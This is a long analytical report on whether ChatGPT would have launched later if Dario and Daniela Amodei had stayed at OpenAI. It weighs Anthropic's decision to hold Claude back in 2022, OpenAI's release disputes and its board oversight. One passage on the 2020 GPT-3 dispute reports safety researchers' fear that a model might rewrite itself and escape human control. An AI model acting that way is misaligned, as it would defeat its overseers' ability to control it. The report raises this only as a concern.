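# Would ChatGPT have launched later than November 2022 if Dario and Daniela Amodei had stayed at OpenAI?

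## The launch, the departure and the exact question

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a million people used it within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. HISTORY.com's editors (2025) give both figures in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.

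About two years before the launch, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI and makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic has since said that it had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back. According to later reporting, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. Together, these claims suggest that ChatGPT would have come later if the Amodeis had stayed, because they might have argued for waiting and OpenAI would have had no Anthropic to race. Whether this follows depends on exactly who would have stayed, what power they would have had, and what else was pushing OpenAI to launch.

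### The Amodeis and the people who left with them

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research together with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's leading scientists. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI had introduced it in May 2020 and soon afterwards began selling access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply.

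Daniela Amodei joined in 2018. She managed engineers, then ran personnel, and finally led safety and policy. Turing Post lists her as vice president of safety and policy, while Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* lists her as a senior vice president. Between them the siblings covered research, safety and policy, but neither title covered products. Mira Murati had led the rollout of the API, and in the same announcement OpenAI made her senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job. Because OpenAI reorganized research and product when Dario left, his old title doesn't show what he would have been in charge of in November 2022.

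Accounts differ on how many people left with them. OpenAI wrote of "a handful" of colleagues. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, counted a dozen researchers and other staff, many of whom had worked on AI safety. Fortune's profile of Daniela lists the siblings and five others as founders. The figures need not conflict, since some people joined the new company without founding it.

The fullest list of names comes from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread in which users pooled what they had seen on Twitter and LinkedIn. They named Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, and added that Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. This information is second-hand, and not everyone named in the thread went to Anthropic. Jacob Jackson, for example, left for a project of his own.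 The thread does show that the departures were spread over some months.

Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Fortune (2025) reports that the founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about the company under its leadership, and some former employees told Kahn that OpenAI's turn towards commercial products had played a role. OpenAI wrote that the founders' new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research."

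### What ChatGPT was made of

ChatGPT was built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, an updated version of GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. Without further training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with a list of more questions. OpenAI turned the model into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer.

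OpenAI (2022) described the procedure in its launch post:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the data behind InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions, recast as dialogue, and trained GPT-3.5 to imitate the result.
2. OpenAI took messages from conversations between trainers and the chatbot, sampled several alternative replies to each, and had trainers rank them from best to worst. From the rankings it trained a second model, the reward model, to score replies.
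3. It then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher scores, and went through the process several times.

The technique was not new. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT, told Manke, an interviewer at UC Berkeley, that the first version resembling the current one came from OpenAI's safety team, in a paper with Paul Christiano as first author. That work used Atari games and simulated robots, and the team later applied the technique to summarizing text.

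Schulman's work on ChatGPT began with WebGPT, a system that used web browsing to help answer questions. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the next version had to hold a conversation because people want to ask follow-up questions and a model sometimes needs to ask what the user meant. His team built that version on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. Browsing was one of its features at first, but the team put less emphasis on browsing once it became clear how much the model could answer without it.

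Meanwhile, other employees were working on what they called a "super-assistant", according to four people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report that Inside Retail reprinted in June 2026. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, came from this group. In *Nick Turley*, he told Rachitsky that "we set out to build a super assistant" and that the code was meant for a hackathon, a short group programming event. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* reports that the hackathon team shipped the product in ten days.

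The accounts differ slightly on who did what. Reuters says Schulman worked on "a chat interface", whereas he mostly describes training a model. The accounts fit best if ChatGPT combined Schulman's chat model with an interface from the super-assistant group. OpenAI's launch post lists both Schulman and Turley in its acknowledgements. If so, the ten days were the time it took to package a model that had been in development for most of a year, and they are a poor guide to how long OpenAI needed to make a chatbot.

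### Why insiders thought it a minor release

By August 2022, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, the stronger successor to GPT-3.5. Early versions excited the staff so much that, as Schulman told Patel, people forgot about chat for a while. He told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tested the chat model, and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Kahn that testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. He told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

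The technology didn't seem new to the people who had made it, either. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team (the group working on getting models to do what users want), said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman added that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was easier to use.

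All these remarks date from after ChatGPT's success, when surprise made a good story. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project whom Heaven interviewed, partly disagreed, saying the private test had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product. But the way OpenAI launched ChatGPT is consistent with the other recollections. On launch day, Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a launch consisting of a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. According to Turley, the working name had been "Chat with GPT-3.5".

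OpenAI also saw the risks as modest. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team did not see the model as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available. OpenAI did some extra red-teaming, in which staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, and GPT-3.5 also produced the unwanted outputs they found. If the Amodeis had stayed, they would have had to judge ChatGPT on what people knew in November 2022, when it was a free demonstration of a model already on sale, without knowing that it would reach 100 million users.

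### The dates

Three dates serve as fixed points. The first is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, presented a chat version of its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT's launch. The next day, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reported that OpenAI's technology was going into Bing and Office. (The article puts the unveiling of Bing chat in January, which is too early.) Bing chat was Microsoft's product, so it does not count as an OpenAI release. But even without ChatGPT, the public might have encountered a chatbot running on an OpenAI model by then.

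OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after it launched ChatGPT. The same day, Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to a wider public after some months of closed testing with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). The 104-day gap is a useful yardstick because, according to the Reuters report, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching their assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. It is not a forecast, because ChatGPT had already changed the world in which both March releases took place, and either might have fallen on another day without it.

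"Delay" means the number of days after 30 November 2022 that OpenAI would have released a free, general chatbot to the public. A launch alongside GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 would be a delay of 104 days, and a launch on 31 October 2022 would be a delay of minus 30 days. The chatbot could have had any name and run on any model, but releasing a better model only through the paid API would not count as a launch.

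### Three versions of staying

The stay scenario, in which the Amodeis do not leave OpenAI at the end of 2020, can mean at least three different things.

In version A, only the two siblings stay. The others still leave and start a rival company. This is the most literal reading of the question and isolates the siblings' influence, but it assumes the others would have left without Dario, who became Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela, who became its president.

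In version B, Anthropic's whole founding group stays at OpenAI, so Anthropic never exists. OpenAI keeps the researchers as well as the siblings, but no one's authority at the company changes.

Version C is the same as B, except that the Amodeis also have a real say over releases. They might have a veto, a seat in the group that decides, or enough standing with Altman that he would not launch over their objection.

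To choose among these, we can use the standard philosophical account of "what would have happened if", from David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). For Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when some possible world in which both A and B occur is closer to the actual world than any world in which A occurs without B. "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979) explains what makes a world close. Roughly, we keep history as it was until shortly before A, bring A about with the smallest possible change to actual events, and let the ordinary laws of nature run from there. We do not normally rewrite the earlier past to make A more natural. In the stay scenario, then, Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion in 2019, the sale of GPT-3 through the API and Altman's position as chief executive all remain in place, as do the disagreements that drove the Amodeis out.

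On Lewis's account, we imagine that the Amodeis change their minds in December 2020 at an OpenAI that is otherwise the same. If we assumed instead that they stayed because OpenAI had already become more cautious, we would be building a later launch into the starting conditions. Version C needs a further change, some concession of power to them, and so is further from actual history than version B. Lewis's test is less help in choosing between A and B. Version A alters fewer decisions, but if the two leaders of the new company had stayed, some of the others might well have stayed as a result.

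### Causes and backup causes

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened when it did. The definition includes timing because an event can trigger an outcome that something else would soon have produced anyway.

Suppose a woman has washing on the line and has set an alarm for half past three to remind her to take it in. At three o'clock a neighbour calls over the fence that it looks like rain, so she takes it in then. The call is a but-for cause of the washing coming in at three, but not of it coming in that afternoon, because the alarm would have reminded her anyway. Without the call, the washing would have come in thirty minutes later, or most of a day later if she had set the alarm for the next morning. The length of the delay depends on when the alarm was set, which we can't learn from the call itself.

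The same goes for ChatGPT. If the reports are right, a rumour about Anthropic triggered the November launch. How much later the launch would have come without the rumour would still depend on the backup causes: the plan for March, pressure from other companies, or a decision by Altman in January that the chat model had gone unreleased for long enough.

The proposed chain of causes is that the Amodeis' departure led to Anthropic, Anthropic's existence led to a rumour, and the rumour led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT. Even if each step holds, in that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one, ChatGPT might still have launched had the Amodeis stayed. Lewis's "Causation" (1973) counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of such steps connects them, even if the second would have happened without the first. In that sense, the Amodeis' departure could be a cause of ChatGPT's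 launch without affecting its date. This report's question is the narrower one of whether ChatGPT would have launched later if they had stayed.

### Three effects on the date

If the Amodeis had stayed, the date could have moved for three separate reasons.

The **restraint effect** is any delay caused by the Amodeis arguing or deciding against a release from inside OpenAI. It would have occurred only if they had objected to releasing ChatGPT and their objection had influenced the decision.

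The **rivalry effect** is any delay caused by OpenAI not having Anthropic to fear as a competitor. It doesn't depend on the Amodeis' opinions, so it would apply even if they had been eager to launch.

The **talent effect** is any earlier launch caused by OpenAI keeping the researchers who instead went to Anthropic and built Claude. Anthropic also hired many people who had never worked at OpenAI, and the effect excludes them.

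How much room each effect has depends on the version of the stay scenario.

| Version | Restraint effect (later) | Rivalry effect (later) | Talent effect (earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the siblings stay | Depends on persuasion | Little or none, unless the rival is slower without them | Small: two people |
| B: the whole group stays, no Anthropic | Depends on persuasion, with more allies | Full | Full |
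| C: as B, with a real say over releases | Strongest | Full | Full |

As a first approximation, the delay is the restraint effect plus the rivalry effect minus the talent effect. If the restraint effect were 20 days, the rivalry effect 60 and the talent effect 30 (invented figures), ChatGPT would have come out 50 days late, on 19 January 2023. But the effects interact, so adding them up can give the wrong answer. If the researchers who stayed had helped OpenAI release a public chatbot by August 2022, a rumour in November could not have sped up the launch, and the rivalry effect would be zero. If the Amodeis had held a veto and used it to block a launch until GPT-4 was ready, pressure from a competitor in the autumn would hardly have mattered.

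## Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022

The main evidence that the Amodeis would have delayed ChatGPT is that in 2022 their own company, Anthropic, had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched one and kept it private. The strength of this evidence depends on why Anthropic waited and how closely its position resembled OpenAI's.

### What Anthropic had, and when

The account closest to the events is in *Core views on AI safety*, a statement of strategy that Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude opened to a wider public. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude "in the spring of 2022" and had decided to use it for safety research before any public deployment. It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. The wording implies that in 2022 Claude was clearly better than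 anything the public could use.

Other accounts place the story in the summer. Singh's magazine article *Anthropic* (2026) describes a company of about 50 people with a working chatbot and a debate on Slack about whether to release it. Time's 2024 profile gives a similar headcount and reports that training finished that summer. The headcount is plausible. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), Anthropic described a team of around 40 when it raised $580 million in April 2022.

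Few people could use the model. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann described in a 2025 interview a "friends and family" version that ran in Slack, so the first users were presumably employees and people they knew.

On Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had "an early version of Claude, Claude 1" in 2022, before ChatGPT. NDTV's report on the interview quotes him giving the year but no month. Other retellings mention early 2022 or March. The spring date deserves the most weight because Anthropic gave it in writing within about a year of the event.

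The spring and summer dates may both be right. Training a chatbot with RLHF takes several rounds, as it did at OpenAI, so Anthropic could have had a first version in May and one good enough to consider releasing in July or August. When ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had held Claude back for 182 days if we count from 1 June, but only 90 days if we count from 1 September.

### Fear of a race and the need for testing

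Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Singh describes the same worry among employees. The concern was that a successful release would give other companies every reason to rush out their own chatbots, and that they might spend less time testing them.

The worry matched the company's general policy. In *Core views*, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. The company also wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks of any kind) and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do.

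Time's profile adds a second reason, that Anthropic wanted to do more safety testing on Claude. A company that only wanted to finish its tests would have released Claude when they were done, whatever its competitors were doing, while one that feared starting a race would have had no reason to release it until somebody else had started one.

Fear of starting a race fits the events better than a need for more testing. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic waited, that "someone else did" release a model, and that the company then felt free to release its own because the race had begun anyway. *Core views* also ties the release to what other companies had made public, and doesn't mention a test that Claude had passed. Testing may still have played a part, as Anthropic took 104 days after ChatGPT's launch to open Claude widely, but a small company could easily have spent those months building a product.

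The two reasons would also have led to different arguments inside OpenAI. If the Amodeis had asked for more testing of ChatGPT, OpenAI could have answered that it was already selling access to GPT-3.5, or agreed to a few more weeks of red-teaming. If they had argued that a free chatbot would start a race, more testing would not have addressed their objection, which would have been just as strong in January or March 2023 unless another company had launched first.

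### How many months the wait gained

"Probably the world gained a few months," Amodei told Kamath. Mann's figure is "six more months".

Six months before ChatGPT's launch was 30 May 2022, so Mann's figure is about right if Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as it had trained the first version in the spring. Amodei's "a few months" is closer if the company first had a releasable chatbot in the summer and would then have needed some weeks to turn it into a product. Mann also describes the model as basic and not optimised for speed, which makes a May release hard to imagine and supports Amodei's vaguer figure.

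Both figures depend on the uncertain assumption that a public Claude would have set off the race that ChatGPT did. Singh notes that hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Anthropic's chatbot, and a slow chatbot from an unknown company might have attracted only a small following. But the companies most likely to race were watching the field closely and might have reacted to Claude even if the public had ignored it.

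The wait may also have achieved less than Anthropic thinks, because competitors can still hear about a private model. When Anthropic posted a summary of *Core views* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI employees, so it was unclear whether holding it back had done much to prevent racing. Another replied that Anthropic could have shown restraint and still put pressure on OpenAI. This commenter ranked the options from the one that speeds up AI development least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it in demonstrations, and releasing it to customers with a lot of publicity. By that ranking, Anthropic avoided the two worst options and ended up with the middle one.

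Even if Amodei's "few months" is correct, it estimates how much sooner the race would have begun if Anthropic had gone first, not how long ChatGPT would have been delayed in the stay scenario. Version B has no Anthropic and no Claude to hold back, so we would need to know how long the same people could have held back a chatbot that belonged to OpenAI.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

The chatbot almost certainly existed. Anthropic's research papers from 2021 and 2022 point to it, and OpenAI had heard about it by late 2022, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*.

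Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. Nearly everything we know about it comes from Anthropic and dates from after ChatGPT's success, when the company had an interest in presenting its second place as a choice. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that the company had written nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees. He thought that all of them would face strong pressure to move faster, and that a company claiming it would resist that pressure should give its readers a fuller explanation.

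Some evidence comes from people outside the company. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter said an Anthropic employee had recently told them that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. Another forum user has recalled a long talk with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. He came away with the impression that Anthropic would build the most advanced models for research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for someone else to go first. He was recalling an impression, and doing so some time later. But they spoke about a month before ChatGPT came out, so if he remembers it correctly, Anthropic did not invent the policy afterwards to explain why OpenAI had launched first.

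As a small company, Anthropic also had practical reasons to wait. It had 40 or 50 staff and had raised its money in April 2022 mainly to build infrastructure for studying large models. It had never run a public product, whereas OpenAI had been serving customers through its API for about two years. A slow model would have made a poor product and been expensive to run, because Anthropic would have had to pay for the computing behind every free conversation.

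These obstacles would have slowed a launch, but they probably don't explain the whole decision. OpenAI's hackathon team needed only ten days to turn a chat model into ChatGPT, and Anthropic had $580 million. Anthropic's staff also debated releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, which they would have had no reason to do if a release had been impossible.

Money may have had more to do with Anthropic's decision to start releasing Claude than with its decision to hold it back. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led Anthropic's funding round in April 2022. FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT's launch, too late to have influenced the decision to hold Claude back, which was made in the summer. In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked why Anthropic was deploying Claude at all if this would intensify the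 AI race. Another recalled that the first limited deployment came roughly two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested. If that recollection is right, Anthropic began to release Claude after a competitor had launched and its own largest funder had just failed, and either event could have been enough to prompt the release.

### Helen Toner's reading

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, gave a favourable account of the decision in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she and her co-authors published in October 2023 with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that would cause the sender to lose something if it broke its word. Such signals make a company's promise to be careful easier to believe.

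Toner and her co-authors distinguish four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, for example through continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

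"Decoding Intentions" classes the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up potential future revenue. The paper argues that by waiting until another company had released a comparable product, Anthropic showed it would avoid setting off the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT's launch.

Toner's judgement carries some weight because she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor of OpenAI, whose board she sat on. But the paper adds little to the evidence about Anthropic's motive. Anthropic had publicly explained its decision seven months earlier, and Toner and her co-authors accepted that the delay was deliberate and asked what it communicated.

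The delay was also an odd signal, because in 2022 most of the world did not know that Anthropic had a chatbot to hold back. Amodei now calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and told Kamath that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it. The company could not have known how much it would lose by waiting, since nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a free chatbot would be. Still, people who feared that Claude would start a race must have thought it would make an impression, so they presumably expected to give up something by waiting.

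Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Singh reports that the founders have told investors of one decision they are "prepared to make all over again", which he presents as the sequel to the story of Claude and ChatGPT. If they mean holding Claude back, they were telling prospective shareholders that they would forgo revenue again, which is more persuasive than saying so to an audience worried about AI safety. The statement also stands out from the rest of the filing. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the prospectus closely in his newsletter thezvi and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By then, however, the founders could praise the decision with little risk, because the company had become enormously valuable despite it.

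### What carries over to OpenAI

Dario Amodei was probably sincere about not wanting to go first, because he waited even though he had a usable chatbot, plenty of money and a staff that was at least discussing a release. He and the other founders had already left OpenAI, partly over related concerns. Mann says in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast transcript, that the group "felt like safety wasn't the top priority there". We know less about Daniela Amodei's views, since the statements about 2022 come from her brother and Mann.

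But at Anthropic, Dario was chief executive. He agreed with the employees who wanted to wait, and he could hold Claude back without having to persuade a superior. Singh attributes the wish to wait to "some employees", which suggests that others were less worried. If so, the people who stayed at OpenAI in version B might not all have taken Dario's side, although many of Anthropic's 50 employees had never worked at OpenAI.

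Anthropic's later conduct suggests that the Amodeis' restraint is real but weakens when competitors are already on the market. In October 2026 Amodei defended the company's record in a long post on X. As Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”*, he said that Anthropic had first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February and had kept them from general release until June, when better safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Altman called the restricted release "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Also in February, however, Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework, and Axios reported that the company had acknowledged that one-sided pledges would not survive if rivals made none. Reuters reported in September that competition was weighing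 on Anthropic's release plans.

In November 2022, no company had released a free, general chatbot of this quality, so the fear of starting a race would have applied to ChatGPT as it had to Claude that summer. But by Anthropic's own account, Claude was well ahead of what the public could use, and releasing it would have shown competitors something new, whereas OpenAI was already selling access to the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Someone who wanted to avoid revealing new capabilities would have had less reason to object to ChatGPT than to Claude, and much more reason to object to GPT-4. The Amodeis might even have preferred a modest launch on GPT-3.5 in November to one alongside GPT-4 in March. If they feared the public's enthusiasm for chatbots, whatever the model, they would have opposed both.

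## Whether the Amodeis could have slowed a release from inside OpenAI

For the Amodeis' caution to have delayed ChatGPT, three things would have to be true:

1. They would have opposed releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.
2. They would have known about the launch in time to object.
3. Their objection would have changed OpenAI's decision.

If any of these three premises is false, the restraint effect is zero. It is easy to overlook that three fairly likely premises can be unlikely to all be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the first has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 60 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

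### Would they have objected?

The most direct evidence would be something the siblings wrote about releases while they worked at OpenAI. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal published a profile of them that drew on old Slack messages from the company. But the messages that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO suggested video games could ease AI job-loss unrest, report says* and Freedom Bunker (2026) describe are about unemployment. Dario suggested that immersive video games might calm political unrest if AI put many people out of work. He was evidently thinking about a world where AI was widely used, but we can't infer from that when he thought OpenAI should release a model.

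The journalist Karen Hao comes closer in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. In the tenth chapter, "Gods and Demons", she describes Dario's view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Dario wanted OpenAI to build larger language models quickly to gain lead time for safety work. That plan only makes sense if the company uses the lead time that way and doesn't lose it through an early release.

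ChatGPT greatly increased the adoption of AI but did little to advance its development, because it gave anyone with a web browser access to an existing kind of model. If Hao has described Dario's view correctly, the launch was close to the opposite of what Dario wanted, so he might have objected even though developers could already use GPT-3.5.

It is unclear how hard Dario would have fought the release. Hao writes that new recruits worried about catastrophic risk "restocked" OpenAI's safety camp after the Amodeis left, so OpenAI had cautious employees in November 2022 and still launched ChatGPT. Those employees may have objected and lost. But Jan Leike and Sandhini Agarwal, whose jobs in alignment and policy were close to the ones the siblings and their allies would have had, both later described ChatGPT as a small step from what OpenAI already offered.

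The Amodeis would also have had to choose which releases to oppose. By the end of 2020, according to Pedro Doria's wiki, OpenAI's product staff increasingly saw the safety camp's objections as performative or out of touch with reality. Opposing every release would have used up the Amodeis' limited goodwill. GPT-4 was already trained when ChatGPT launched, so they would have had good reason to save that goodwill for the argument over the much stronger model.

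Given his decision about Claude that summer, Dario would probably have said he disliked the idea of a free public chatbot. He would have been less likely to risk his position to stop one that his colleagues expected few people to notice.

### Would they have known in time?

Some people with more formal power than the Amodeis did not know about the launch beforehand. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had received no advance notice and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

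Toner repeated the claim in a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the board, so she must have meant the directors who did not work at the company.

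Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". The Reuters report in The Standard places this in the period when the company was preparing the launch, but directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter can only have complained afterwards. As Zilis described it, they objected to the lack of notice, which doesn't show that they thought the chatbot was dangerous or would have voted to hold it back.

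Neither witness is neutral. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Toner's account is stronger because she gave it two years before the trial and OpenAI did not dispute it in its reply. In that reply, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter* quotes, board chair Bret Taylor said an independent review had found that the directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. He did not deny that they had been left to find out about ChatGPT for themselves.

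The Amodeis, however, would have been executives, and people inside the company knew about ChatGPT after months of development and testing. If Daniela had still led safety and policy, people who reported to her would have done some of the testing.

The siblings would therefore have known about the model for months, but perhaps not about the launch date. According to later reports, Altman gave the order to launch about two weeks beforehand, which is long enough to object but not to organize much opposition. Altman might also have told them something different from what he told the product team. The Standard quotes testimony from Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time of the launch, that he had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Hao reports that Dario complained of something similar in the Microsoft deal, where Altman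 would tell people what they wanted to hear and they would find out too late that he had misled them.

If the siblings had heard about the launch, the outside directors might have heard too. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, says that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was on OpenAI's board when she joined. Had she stayed at the company and he kept his seat, at least one outside director would probably have known about ChatGPT before it appeared on Twitter. The board could then have asked Altman to wait, but whether it did would have depended on what the directors thought of a modest research demonstration. Their later anger at not being told is poor evidence of what they would have thought.

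### The dispute over GPT-3 in 2020

The Amodeis objected to the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 API, which opened in June 2020, about six months before they left. What happened then can help us judge whether an objection would have changed the decision to launch ChatGPT. The accounts below come from two summaries of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, one on Doria's wiki and the other in SuperSummary's study guide.

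Altman wanted OpenAI to sell access to its models because the income would pay for further research. The company set up an Applied division under Murati to build the API and plan how to make money from it. But the safety camp around Dario and Daniela Amodei feared extreme risks from AI and wanted to move more slowly.

The dispute intensified when employees discovered that GPT-3 was surprisingly good at writing code. This delighted the product staff, but the safety camp worried that such a model might help speed up its own development or, in SuperSummary's account, rewrite itself and escape human control.

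Both sides made their case on safety grounds. Leaders of the Applied division thought that giving outsiders controlled access to the model was the safest way to learn how it behaved in the real world, and the quickest way to earn money. The safety researchers replied that it was dangerous to expose the model to the world before testing it enough. Neither side could persuade the other by testing alone, because they disagreed about whether the most informative tests came before or after the release.

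Pedro Doria's wiki describes a deadlock that lasted until rumours spread that Google might soon release a similar system. The rumours weakened the case for waiting, and OpenAI went ahead. Google turned out to be more cautious with its language model, LaMDA, than OpenAI was with GPT-3.

The objectors seem to have won little, if anything. OpenAI released GPT-3 with controlled access, which the Applied division had been proposing anyway. Customers could not download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and at first OpenAI let in only a limited number of developers. After the release, the safety team kept asking for tighter controls, and according to SuperSummary, OpenAI largely overruled them.

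Only the wiki's summary of Hao's reporting mentions the Google rumours, so that part of the story depends on one retelling. Hao has no obvious reason to favour either side, since she is almost as critical of Anthropic as of OpenAI. In *Gods and Demons* she writes that the two opposing camps in AI were "preaching from the same bible".

The word "deadlock" suggests that Altman did not simply ignore the safety camp. The Amodeis and their allies apparently held up a product for some time, and they lost when a rumour made waiting look like letting a competitor take the lead.

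This makes the restraint effect depend on the rivalry effect. In version A, OpenAI could still have heard a rumour in November 2022 that its former employees were about to launch a chatbot. An objection from the siblings would then probably have failed, as it did in 2020. In version B there is no Anthropic, and a disagreement might have continued until a rumour about another company ended it. But the Google rumour seems to have been enough to end the disagreement in 2020, even though Google released nothing, so a rumour could have alarmed OpenAI in version B as well.

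The objectors in the GPT-3 dispute had a better case in 2020 than they would have had against ChatGPT, because GPT-3 could do things that no public model could and OpenAI had no experience of selling such a model. By November 2022, the Applied division could point to more than two years of outside use. But OpenAI expected the API to bring in money, whereas ChatGPT was free and its makers had modest hopes for it. If Altman had seen ChatGPT as a minor demonstration and had seen no competitor coming, he would have lost little by agreeing to wait until January to avoid a conflict.

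The Amodeis' side had done better over GPT-2 in 2019. Dario and Jack Clark argued against releasing the full model because they feared misuse, and OpenAI released a partial version first and the full model months later (Fortune, 2025). But that decision was about publishing research, and OpenAI had no customers waiting for the model or product division asking for a release date. ChatGPT was part research release and part consumer product, so it fell somewhere between the two cases.

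### Who could have stopped the launch

Altman decided when to release ChatGPT and could release it without telling the outside directors, although OpenAI's nonprofit board formally governed the company and could dismiss him as chief executive. Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to Silicon UK. Directors with inaccurate information about the safeguards would have found it hard to judge a release even if they had known about it in advance.

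Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model and the board has a "right to reverse decisions", according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. OpenAI published the framework more than a year after launching ChatGPT and a few weeks after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. We can't assume that anyone followed such a procedure in November 2022, and a right to reverse a release is much less useful once a million people are using the product.

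The obvious place to raise a safety objection would have been the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that is separate from the board of directors. OpenAI (2023) described it in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It approves decisions by either company to deploy models "above a certain capability threshold", but does not review decisions to train them.

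In the same update, OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". ChatGPT came out before GPT-4, so the Deployment Safety Board apparently did not review ChatGPT. OpenAI has not said so explicitly, but its published system cards, which are reports on a system's behavior and risks, are consistent with this. Before it made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, it had published only two, one for GPT-4 and one for the image generator DALL-E 2.

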